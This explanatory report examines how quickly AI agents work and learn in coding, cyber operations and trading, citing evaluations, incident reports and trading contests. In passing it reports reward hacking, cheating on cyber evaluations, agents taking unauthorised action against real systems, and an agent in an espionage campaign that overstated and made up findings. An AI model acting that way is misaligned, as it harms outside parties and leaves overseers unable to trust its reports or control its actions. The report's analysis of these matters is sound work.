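Smaller models run faster still. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks AI tools, noted in February that OpenAI was serving GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at over 1,200 tokens a second, and that a chip built by the start-up Taalas ran a small 2024 model at 17,000. Cerebras (2026) claims more than 4,400 tokens a second for a mid-sized open model on its latest machine.

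At 750 tokens a second, a model writes more than 500 words a second, over a hundred times as fast as most people read. That is close to the speed-up of 100 in the earlier examples, if writing speed is a fair measure of thinking speed. This measure may overstate the model's advantage, because a model can use many more words than a person to reach the same decision.

Faster models exposed delays that OpenAI's engineers had been able to ignore. Yu and Nathan recount that earlier models wrote about 65 tokens a second, slowly enough to hide the time OpenAI's own servers spent checking and preparing each request. At nearly 1,000 tokens a second, users were waiting for those servers. In the TraceLab logs, the median Codex step produced 184 tokens, which takes 3 seconds at the logged speed, after an estimated delay of 3.1 seconds before the first token. Writing 16 times faster, at 1,000 tokens a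 second, would cut the whole step only from 6.1 seconds to 3.3, because the initial delay would remain.

OpenAI's engineers removed much of the delay in their own system by keeping a connection open and storing the earlier conversation instead of processing it again with every request. Agents then finished their work up to 40% faster. Two months was enough because the delay came from software that OpenAI could rewrite.

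Buyers pay heavily for speed. In February 2026 Anthropic charged six times the normal price, before an introductory discount, for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast, whereas Hanson had assumed that a given piece of thinking would cost the same at any speed over a wide range. The uses that OpenAI suggests for its fastest service include repairing a system during an outage, assessing suspicious transactions and answering a shopper before the shopper gives up. All are digital, and in each one somebody is waiting or losing money. These suggestions are evidence of where vendors expect owners to use fast agents, though a sales page cannot show where owners actually use them.

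### The same loop as practice

The loop that fixes the calendar can also train the model through *reinforcement learning*, which is training by scored trial and error. A developer copies a software project as it stood before somebody fixed a known bug, hides the tests that came with the fix, and lets the model attempt its own fix in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment. The hidden tests score the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The developer then deletes the sandbox and starts again from the same copy.

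Willison reports that Cursor ran hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once to train its coding model, and that its rival Windsurf ran tens of thousands. If 100,000 sandboxes each completed an attempt every 4.3 minutes, the average length of a request in the TraceLab logs, they would complete 33 million attempts a day. The chips that run the model would probably limit the number of attempts before the sandboxes did. Attempts in the same round do not depend on one another, so only the adjustments to the model must happen one after another.

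Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, called this kind of training the major new stage of 2025 in a review of the year (quoted in Willison, 2025). A month earlier, he had named three conditions for it (also quoted in Willison, 2025). A job's environment must be *resettable*, so that the model can start a new attempt, *efficient*, so that it can make many attempts, and *rewardable*, meaning that an automatic process can score each one. He considers this kind of verifiability the best predictor of which jobs the new systems will learn to do well.

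The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a similar claim in what he calls the verifier's law. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), he writes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and lists five properties that make it so:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
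- the check tracks real quality closely;
- the check can rank solutions as better or worse, beyond marking them right or wrong.

Neither list requires the work to be digital. Wei's own examples include a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate, and an essay, which is as digital as the calendar program but may take longer to fact-check than to write. Yet Wei also attributes the much faster progress in the digital world than in the physical world to speed of iteration, treating quick checking as a feature of digital work in general. His criteria support a narrower claim, that progress has been fastest where results can be checked quickly.

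His main evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed. He also observes that benchmarks without quick, agreed scoring tend not to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because tasks that are hard to check would seldom have been among the benchmarks, whether or not AI could do them.

Automatic checks can also teach the wrong thing. If the hidden test covers only February 2028, a model could pass by returning 29 whenever the year is 2028. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. When each check takes seconds, a model can get millions of chances to exploit a flaw in it. Beren (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, argues that reward hacking has become worse and more sophisticated as companies have done more of this training, and cites as one result the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents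 attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### How far coding agents have come

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do unaided, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its January 2026 estimates put the horizon at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. In those estimates, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR's May 2026 update, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put the horizon at at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

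The figures are less precise than the smooth trend suggests. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in June 2026 it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Of the 228 tasks behind the January estimates, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Its range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. Changes to the task list and the testing software had just raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%.

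The time horizon counts human working hours, so it does not show how long the agent ran or how much faster it was than the person. The tasks come from software engineering and research, and METR can score them. Wei and Karpathy would predict rapid progress on such tasks, and the doubling time shortened in the years when companies took up training against automatic checks. The models also changed in other ways over the same period, so that training may not be the only cause. Because all the tasks have usable scores, the results do not show how agents progress on work that lacks them.

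### Half a million lines in eleven days

Translating the program Bun was a much larger job than fixing a calendar bug, and it shows what a computer's check can involve. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its co-founder Jarred Sumner, who now works at Anthropic, used Claude Code to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, and published his account in July 2026.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner split 64 agents into four groups, each with its own copy of the project. He barred them from running slow commands, including Cargo, the tool that normally compiles Rust projects. For two days they translated 535,496 lines of Zig without checking whether any of the result would compile. Each change went through two reviews for faults before an agent saved it. When the translation was finished, none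 of it compiled, and the agents cleared about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours, or about one error for every 335 lines of the original.

Sumner postponed compiling until the code was written, instead of compiling after each edit as usual. This worked because the trials hardly depended on one another. An agent translating one file seldom needs to know whether another file compiles, and the Zig code already showed what every part should do. If the 64 agents had waited on the compiler after each edit, it would have delayed every change.

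Compiling proves little about whether a program behaves correctly. In the account quoted by Willison (2026), Sumner did not expect the experiment to succeed until a few days in, when a high share of Bun's tests began to pass. The finished change added more than a million lines, too many for a person to review in the usual way, so he relied on adversarial review and a test suite with a million assertions (individual checks) that work whatever language Bun is written in. He spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output for problems and telling Claude to change the process when he found them.

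The tests for checking the translation therefore existed before the work began. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by putting in effort beforehand, and Bun's developers had done so for their own reasons. A translation is also unusually easy to check because the old program already gives the correct output for any input. Someone who asks for a new program has no old one to compare it with, and must use judgement to choose the tests. Keles, a blogger whose work Wei recommends, argues that two people would not write exactly the same tests for the same system.

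The final check was use by real users, which took longer. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June 2026, and Sumner reported that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found signs of a version of Bun not yet publicly released. This independently supports the claim that the port was in use, but the claim that it caused few problems relies on Sumner's report alone. Anthropic, which sells the agent, says its developers translated ten code packages in a month, each tens to hundreds of thousands of lines long.

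### Proofs that check themselves

Mathematics can be checked more strictly than software because mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify them. A software test covers only the cases its author thought of, while a Lean check covers everything the theorem claims. The check does not show whether the formal statement is what the mathematician meant, so somebody still has to read the statement and its definitions. These may fill only a page when the proof fills hundreds.

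In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI cautions that the results without them could contain errors. All the manuscripts are digital and come from the same model, but a reader with Lean can check a formal proof straight away, while an ordinary manuscript has to wait for one of the few specialists able to judge it. A model that writes papers faster would only add to the specialists' backlog, unless it also translated the papers into Lean.

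For some mathematical problems, a computer can quickly score a proposed answer without a formal proof. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller hexagons of equal size. Any proposed arrangement is easy to measure, and a better one fits in a smaller outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve system works on such problems by repeatedly proposing answers and keeping those that score well. It doesn't need to learn anything that carries over to other problems, because the aim is only to find one good arrangement.

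### Where software is slow

Some software work involves waits as long as those in a laboratory. Researchers who design AI models write code, but the largest training runs take weeks or months on thousands of chips. Suppose a researcher thinks about a design for 80 hours and the run then takes 60 days. Thinking faster could speed up the project by at most a factor of 1.06, which is much closer to the limit for the wet-lab experiment than for the software change, although all the work is digital. Small trial runs help to the extent that they predict full-size results. OpenAI says its researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, but can now complete several rounds in a working day with its fastest service. Generating text faster does not shorten an experiment, so the gain must come mainly from preparing experiments and interpreting results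 sooner. This suggests that the experiments were fairly short.

More often, the agent is waiting for a person. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. A study of 802 developers working with AI tools (He and colleagues, July 2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests. If each one took as long to review as before, developers who had spent a fifth of their week reviewing would now spend more than two-fifths. Agents can do some of the reviewing, as they did for Bun, but then someone has to decide how far to trust them.

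The gain from AI coding shrinks further between review and use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* They found no corresponding rise in downloads. If a release were a simple sequence of steps, and AI made only the coding 2.8 times as fast, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had taken about 36% of the time. The real share could be quite different, since 180% is the top of the range and developers may produce more code without intending to release more often.

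## Cyber operations: quick attempts and slow human repairs

Attacking and defending computer networks takes many of the same skills as programming, but here other people work against the agent and can change the system while it works. An attacker looks for a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone do things the computer's owner never allowed, and *exploits* it to get in. A defender watches for intruders and looks for the same flaws to fix them, usually by installing a *patch*, a corrected piece of the program.

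Cyberattacks suit a fast agent because a computer usually responds to a request within a fraction of a second. The result is also hard to mistake, since the agent can either open the protected file or not. A developer can restore a practice network from a saved copy after each attempt, so the agent can easily practice again. Such a network meets all three of Karpathy's conditions for training.

Many cyber exercises hide a piece of text, called a flag, in a vulnerable system, and participants solve the exercise by returning that text. A program can check the answer instantly, but it will also pass an agent that got the flag in a way the designer didn't intend. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

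### Practice networks

AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks much as METR does for software, but it requires an 80% success rate and gives each model a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes of an expert's time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then scored well above that trend, and AISI could not tell whether growth had sped up.

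Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found a similar pace, with a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software from METR's data, so cyber skills have improved about as fast as programming. Cyber and software tasks are both digital and quick to check, so their pace doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations.

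The estimates depend on a few long tasks. Only six tasks in AISI's set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the whole set and relied on estimates for the rest.

The measured time horizon also depends on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the newest models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is longer than any task in the set as AISI described it in May, so it comes partly from extending a fitted curve.

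Scores on cyber and programming tasks kept rising as AISI allowed more tokens, but on HealthBench, a set of questions about health, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Answering health questions is as digital as attacking a network, so the contrast supports feedback as the cause. But AISI lists the matter as an open question, and a health question may simply need less work than a long cyber task.

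AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, practice networks on which an attack takes many connected steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model became the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Some of Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck, because each version had only ten attempts.

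Another range, Cooling Tower, focuses on *operational technology*, the computers that control machinery in places such as factories and power stations. This makes it a good place to see whether digital agents struggle where software meets the physical world. Mythos Preview failed there in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that surround the industrial ones. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in May, half its success rate on The Last Ones. The two networks pose different problems, so the lower rate may have nothing to do with machinery. Someone attacking a real plant would also have to wait for the equipment to respond, a delay that a practice range may not reproduce.

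### An espionage campaign

AISI measures an agent's effort in tokens, so its results do not show how quickly agents work against real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives some idea of their speed. It describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic judges to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

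Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent spent two to six hours collecting and sorting data, and the person spent five to twenty minutes deciding which data to take.

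If the shorter times go together and the longer times go together, the person accounted for only 3% to 5% of the time in these examples, compared with at least 64% in the TraceLab logs of coding sessions. The figure for the attacks may be somewhat low, because Anthropic's minutes cover only the reviewing, and an agent may have waited longer for somebody to start.

If all the agent's hours had been thinking time, instant thinking would have made these stages 19 to 31 times as fast. Some of those hours must have gone to waiting for the target's computers and the agent's own tools, so the maximum speedup was lower. There was still much more to gain from speed here than in an ordinary coding session.

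At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day. Even the corrected rate doesn't measure how fast any one agent thought, because the operators ran groups of agents against several targets at once.

The agent's own errors slowed the work. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, so the operators had to check its claims. Some false claims were easy to expose, because a stolen password that does not work fails on the first try. The agent also presented public information as an important discovery, which only someone who knows what is public would notice. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

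The case is evidence of how people deploy agents. People chose the work and the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose to get it to take part, so its involvement is no evidence of what an agent would prefer to do. The percentages are Anthropic's estimates, and the company can see only how people use its own models.

Such an operation was unusual in 2025. *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of break-in investigations by Google's Mandiant, attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures (Kutscher, 2026). It does not treat 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

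During 2026, agents in tests at AI companies and at AISI took unauthorised action against real outside systems. This is evidence that capable agents can act on live networks, but not that they prefer such work, because testers had given them cyber tasks.

### A live target does not reset

AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI does not claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A failed attempt on a live network may alert defenders, who can shut the agent out and repair the flaw it was using, whereas an agent on a practice network loses only the time it takes to try again.

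Each attempt carries a risk of detection, however quickly the agent makes it. If every failure had a 5% chance of alerting somebody, an agent that failed 20 times would remain unnoticed only 36% of the time, whether the failures took a minute or a month. An agent that can practise on millions of resettable copies of a system may get only a few tries at the real one. Speed still helps, because a fast agent can do more thinking before each attempt.

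Many criminal groups buy access from others who have already broken in. The median time between the break-in and the handover was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The groups achieved this by preparing the handover in advance, so the drop is not evidence of faster thinking. Spies, by contrast, want to stay unnoticed. Intruders of all kinds went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, but the median for espionage was 122 days, and Kutscher mentions one type of malware that stayed in place for nearly 400. A spy who needs four months of access has to act rarely enough to escape notice, and thinking faster does not shorten that time.

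Defenders get less clear feedback than attackers. An attacker who gets in knows it immediately, but a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder. In 2025, organisations were the first to find evidence of an intrusion in only 52% of Mandiant's investigations. In the rest, they learned of it from the attacker or someone else. Monitoring a network is entirely digital work, but defenders can wait weeks to learn whether it worked.

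### Exploits before patches

In 2018, defenders had an average of 63 days between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixed, according to Google analysts cited in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning that, on average, the first attack came before the patch. These figures cover only exploited flaws, and a few that attackers had used secretly for months could lower the average considerably.

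AI agents can have had little to do with most of that fall, since by AISI's account the best models of early 2024 could barely complete cyber tasks meant for beginners. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announced the company's annual study of data breaches, nevertheless credits AI with cutting the time defenders have from months to hours. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, the study's researchers attributed the rise in attacks through software flaws more to slow patching than to AI. The study's data end in October 2025, before the release of the models that did best in AISI's tests.

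Repairs have meanwhile become slower. Much of the evidence concerns flaws that attackers are known to have used, as listed by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives Verizon's figures for more than 13,000 organisations. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) adds an analysis by Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with over a billion repair records. In the table, an instance is one flaw on one system.

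| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first attack | −1 day | −7 days (estimate) |
| Median time from detecting a flaw to repairing it fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of listed flaws that organisations repaired fully | 38% | 26% |
| Share of instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% |

Abbasi also reports that the median time from detection to repair stayed at 9 days. That figure probably describes single instances that somebody fixed, while the 43-day figure measures the time until an organisation has dealt with the flaw everywhere.

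Organisations repaired more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number of instances in Qualys's records had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million. In 2025, some organisations fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws they thought likely to be attacked before CISA listed them, 30% more than the year before, but the share fixed this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

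Little of the delay is time spent thinking. Somebody has to decide which flaws matter most, find an hour when the system can be switched off, and get approval for the change. If a 43-day repair included eight hours of thinking, an agent that thought instantly would still need 42 days and 16 hours. Verizon suggests that its data may be a first measurement of the "speed of light" for repairs. According to the security company runZero, Verizon's study found that organisations at their very best fix 30% to 40% of instances in the first week after detecting them.

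The comparison with light is too strong, because people set the approval rules and can change them, just as OpenAI's engineers rewrote the server software that was slowing their faster models. Abbasi wants automated systems to confirm which flaws are dangerous and repair them without waiting for staff. Qualys sells such a product, but the argument does follow from its numbers, because extra staff and tools have not moved the limit in three years. Approval also guards against faulty patches, which can stop a hospital's booking system just as an attack can. Anyone who removes the check needs another way to learn that a patch is safe.

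Agents can already help defenders find flaws, the part of the work that gives quick answers. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using models to look for faults in the setup of AISI's own research platform. But every flaw an agent finds goes into the same queue for repair. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a backlog of reported flaws that has forced some reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Faster discovery has made more work for the people who check the reports, as extra pull requests have in software.

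How long defenders have to clear that queue depends partly on which models attackers can get. AISI found that two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Anthropic could close the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign, but no company can cut off an attacker who runs a downloaded model. Defenders with access to the newest models can therefore use them to search for flaws some months before attackers can download comparable ones. Four to seven months is about three to five times the median repair time, but in 2025 organisations fully repaired only about a quarter of the flaws on CISA's list.

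## Trading: orders in microseconds, verdicts in years

A trader, like a network intruder, works against people who respond to what the trader does. An exchange's computers match a buyer with a seller within microseconds (millionths of a second), but the trader then learns only that the purchase went through. Whether the purchase was good depends on later prices, which move so much by chance that one profit is almost no evidence of skill.

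### Telling skill from luck

Investors often judge a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, *S*. This is the average yearly return above what cash would earn, divided by the *volatility*, the typical yearly swing around that average. A strategy that beats cash by 10% a year with a volatility of 10% has an *S* of 1. After *T* years, chance will typically have moved the average return by the volatility divided by √*T*, a quantity called the standard error. The average return is then *S*√*T* standard errors above zero, a relation that Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, use to ask whether a fund manager was skilful or lucky. The usual minimum for a convincing result is two standard errors, which takes

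*T* = (2/*S*)² years

That is 16 years for an *S* of 0.5, four years for 1, one year for 2 and about 15 days for 10. The US stock market has had an *S* of roughly 0.4 over the long run, so showing that shares beat cash takes about 25 years by this standard.

Even these waits are optimistic. A strategy with a true *S* of 1 would pass the test only about half the time after four years, because bad luck is as likely as good, and about five times in six after nine years. If a person needs three months to design such a strategy and four years to judge it, instant thinking would speed up the cycle by a factor of 1.06 at most, about the same as for a two-month AI training run.

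Only frequent trading shortens the wait to learn whether a strategy works. Suppose a trader guesses whether a price will rise or fall, wins or loses the same amount each time, and is right 53% of the time. Distinguishing that skill from coin-flipping takes about 1,100 guesses. That is more than four years of trading at one guess a day, but less than three trading days at one a minute.

However, the guesses must concern separate price movements. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* gives an example from Alpha Arena, the start-up's contest in which language models traded cryptocurrency with real money. In October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought bitcoin with borrowed money. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the system prompted it 443 times for a decision, and each time it kept the position, until the price reached a target it had set at the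 start. Those 443 decisions produced one outcome, a gain of about $1,840 before fees. When the contest ended two weeks later, Claude's account had fallen from $10,000 to $5,799.

Costs also limit how often a trader can usefully guess. Suppose a share typically moves 2% in a day, and buying and then selling it costs 0.1%. The trader who is right 53% of the time gains an average of 0.12% per daily guess before costs and 0.02% after them, and confirming a profit that small would take about 160 years. The share typically moves only 0.1% in a minute, so a one-minute guess gains about 0.006% before costs, a sixteenth of what the trade costs. Therefore, mainly firms that trade very cheaply can find out quickly whether their trading is profitable. These include market makers, which offer to buy and sell all day and earn the small gap between the two prices.

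### Where microseconds matter

Alpha Arena asked each model for a decision every two or three minutes. Faster models would come closer to the exchange's speed but would not match it. At 750 tokens a second, the speed OpenAI advertises for its fastest service, a model takes about 1,300 microseconds to write one token, which is often only part of a word. An exchange that needs 50 microseconds per order could process about 26 orders in that time.

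The fastest trades need little thought. When two exchanges briefly quote different prices for the same share, a program only has to subtract one price from the other, and most of the profit goes to whoever acts first. Specialised programs dominate these trades because they do one fixed calculation on hardware placed next to the exchange's own computers. High-frequency trading firms were profiting from this speed long before language models existed. A language model can still write and adjust these programs between trading sessions. This is ordinary software work, except that developers can tell unusually quickly whether the result makes money.

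A general-purpose agent may be more useful for trading on news, since a trader has to understand a headline before acting on it. Lopez-Lira (2025) reports in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* that language models are good at forecasting price movements from headlines. But Wang (2026) found in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* that an hour after a headline appeared in 2026, its remaining effect on the price was too small to measure. Both findings can be true if the advantage lasts only minutes, or if it has shrunk as more traders use the same tools.

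### Contests on live markets

The first Alpha Arena season gave six models $10,000 each and ended on 3 November 2025 after about 17 days. The models received prices and trading volumes but no news. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42% and 59%.

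Borrowing makes such results very noisy. If an account swings by about 10% a day, chance alone would typically leave it about 41% up or down after 17 days, so Qwen's 22% gain is well within the range of luck. The four large losses are harder to dismiss as luck, because Nof1 had already seen in early test runs that the models traded too often for tiny gains, which were consumed by fees.

A second round late in 2025 ran eight models through four contests on US technology shares for two weeks. According to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), the models lost about a third of the money overall, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests. A model without skill would rarely do that if the contests were independent, but they covered the same two weeks and the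 same kind of shares, so one lucky habit, such as betting on falling prices, could have made money in all four.

Models' rankings have not carried over to other markets. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes ten models that traded on live currency data for six weeks from April 2026. Results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, which had come second in the first Alpha Arena. The two tests used different model versions and markets, and the school calls its findings a snapshot.

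*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger record. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 accounts, each run by a language model, traded small cryptocurrency tokens with their owners' real money. Only 16.2% finished in profit, and the median account kept 49% of its value. Every swap carried a 2.3% fee, so fees alone would have halved an account that was swapped in full thirty times. The organisers also periodically eliminated the weakest token. The result therefore depends at least as much on the contest's rules as on the models' judgement.

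A second group of agents, which Barton and colleagues followed from June to August, lost money even before fees. These agents traded cryptocurrency contracts, mostly with pretend money at live prices. By late July they had lost $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over four days in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human traders on the same exchange. The researchers took the human traders from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful ones.

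The most favourable result is in *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that its system's practice account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 14.4%. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so the gain is not evidence that a language model can trade. The account also had a larger fall than the fund during that period.

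The table applies the formula to these trials. The last column shows the minimum Sharpe ratio a strategy would need for skill to be detectable at two standard errors in the time available.

| Trial | Length | *S* needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, second round | 14 days | 10.2 |
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | 9.3 |
| Token contest (Barton and colleagues) | 21 days | 8.3 |
| Currency trading (HKU Business School) | 6 weeks | 5.9 |
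| Practice account (Jia and colleagues) | 170 days | 2.9 |

Adding more models to a contest does not make up for its short length, because all the models face the same market. Bloomberg's report mentions a blogger who tracked 11 such contests. Each had at least one profitable model, as luck would produce, but the median model made money in only two.

Models do better on financial questions with clear answers. The market maker Optiver gave language models the exam it sets its interns and, in *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, called them surprisingly good at learning the basics. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha asks models to predict the direction of company earnings estimates, and ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. These tasks are no more digital than trading, but the answers can be marked right or wrong, and hundreds of companies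 report earnings each quarter.

### Replaying the past

A trader who cannot wait years for results can run a *backtest*, which applies a strategy to past prices. A computer can replay ten years of trading in minutes, so backtests give fast feedback, like the sandboxes where coding agents practise. Unlike sandboxes, though, backtests are limited by the number of independent price movements in the past, and replaying those faster does not add any.

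Speed can make the verdict worse, because a faster agent can try more strategies and one may look good by chance. *Week 10*, a set of university course slides, estimates that the highest Sharpe ratio among *N* strategies with no skill will be roughly √(2 ln *N*/*T*) over *T* years. With four years of history, a person who tries ten such strategies should expect a best ratio of about 1, and an agent that tries a million should expect about 2.6. (The formula runs somewhat high, especially for small *N*.) A ratio of 2.6 over four years would be more than five standard errors above zero in a test of a single strategy, but here luck alone would produce it. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) reports that people evaluating backtests commonly halve the reported Sharpe ratio to allow for this kind of searching.

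Language models also retain information about past markets from their training data. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested five trading systems, all built on GPT-4o, on two quarters of 2021, which the model's training data could have covered, and two quarters of 2024, which it could not. All five did much worse in 2024, and the Sharpe ratio of one of the more robust systems fell by 56%. Half a year is too short to measure any one system's ratio well, but the drop in all five suggests that retained information had improved their 2021 results.

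A small timing error can make a losing trading rule look profitable in a test. Wang used 2026 data to test a simple rule that buys shares after good company news and bets against them after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But some of those headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading on news that had not yet been published. With the correct publication times, it lost 0.07% per trade.

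Wang then removed these errors and ran six small and mid-sized models through a rising market, a falling market and a crash, for 91 runs in all. He measured *alpha*, the part of a return that does not come from holding the market or a broad type of share. No run had an alpha clearly different from zero. Single runs are weak evidence, because a year of trading leaves alpha uncertain by about 7.2 percentage points, so only an advantage of around 14% a year would have been detectable. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 points apart on average. The combined runs give stronger evidence that these models had little or no skill, with an average alpha of −2.3% a year and a likely range of −4.7% to 0.1%. Removing the headlines made no measurable difference to their returns.

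The shortage of market history also limits training. A developer can reset a backtest and score it automatically, which appears to satisfy Karpathy's conditions. But a model that is trained on the same few decades millions of times can earn a high score by learning patterns that arose by chance.

### What trading firms do

Large financial firms use language models to read news, draft memos and detect fraud, but Bloomberg's report found that they still keep a person involved when trading real money. This is consistent with *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from the Bank of England's deputy governor to a committee of Parliament. Breeden writes that financial firms have not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that threatens the whole system. She expects the risks to grow, possibly quickly, because more firms intend to use it. The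 letter gives no figure for how many firms let agents trade. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* includes a survey figure of 52% of finance firms using agentic AI, but that covers the whole industry, not just trading.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, added a section on generative AI to its yearly report in December 2025. The law firm Sidley's summary, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), lists continuing human monitoring as essential and suggests that firms may need to track what agents do and restrict their access to systems. Those controls would slow a fast agent. Breeden said in June 2026 that having a person approve every agent action was unlikely to be realistic.

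The Bank is also simulating markets to learn when AI traders would act alike and make a crisis worse. Barton and colleagues recorded a small case of similar behavior on 1 March 2026, when 1,544 of their 3,454 active accounts, all running the same model, bought the same token within an hour.

Public results may understate what agents can do. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no trading bot with a lasting advantage, but he expects anyone who builds one to keep quiet about it. Secrecy would also slow the spread of a working method by keeping rivals from copying it.

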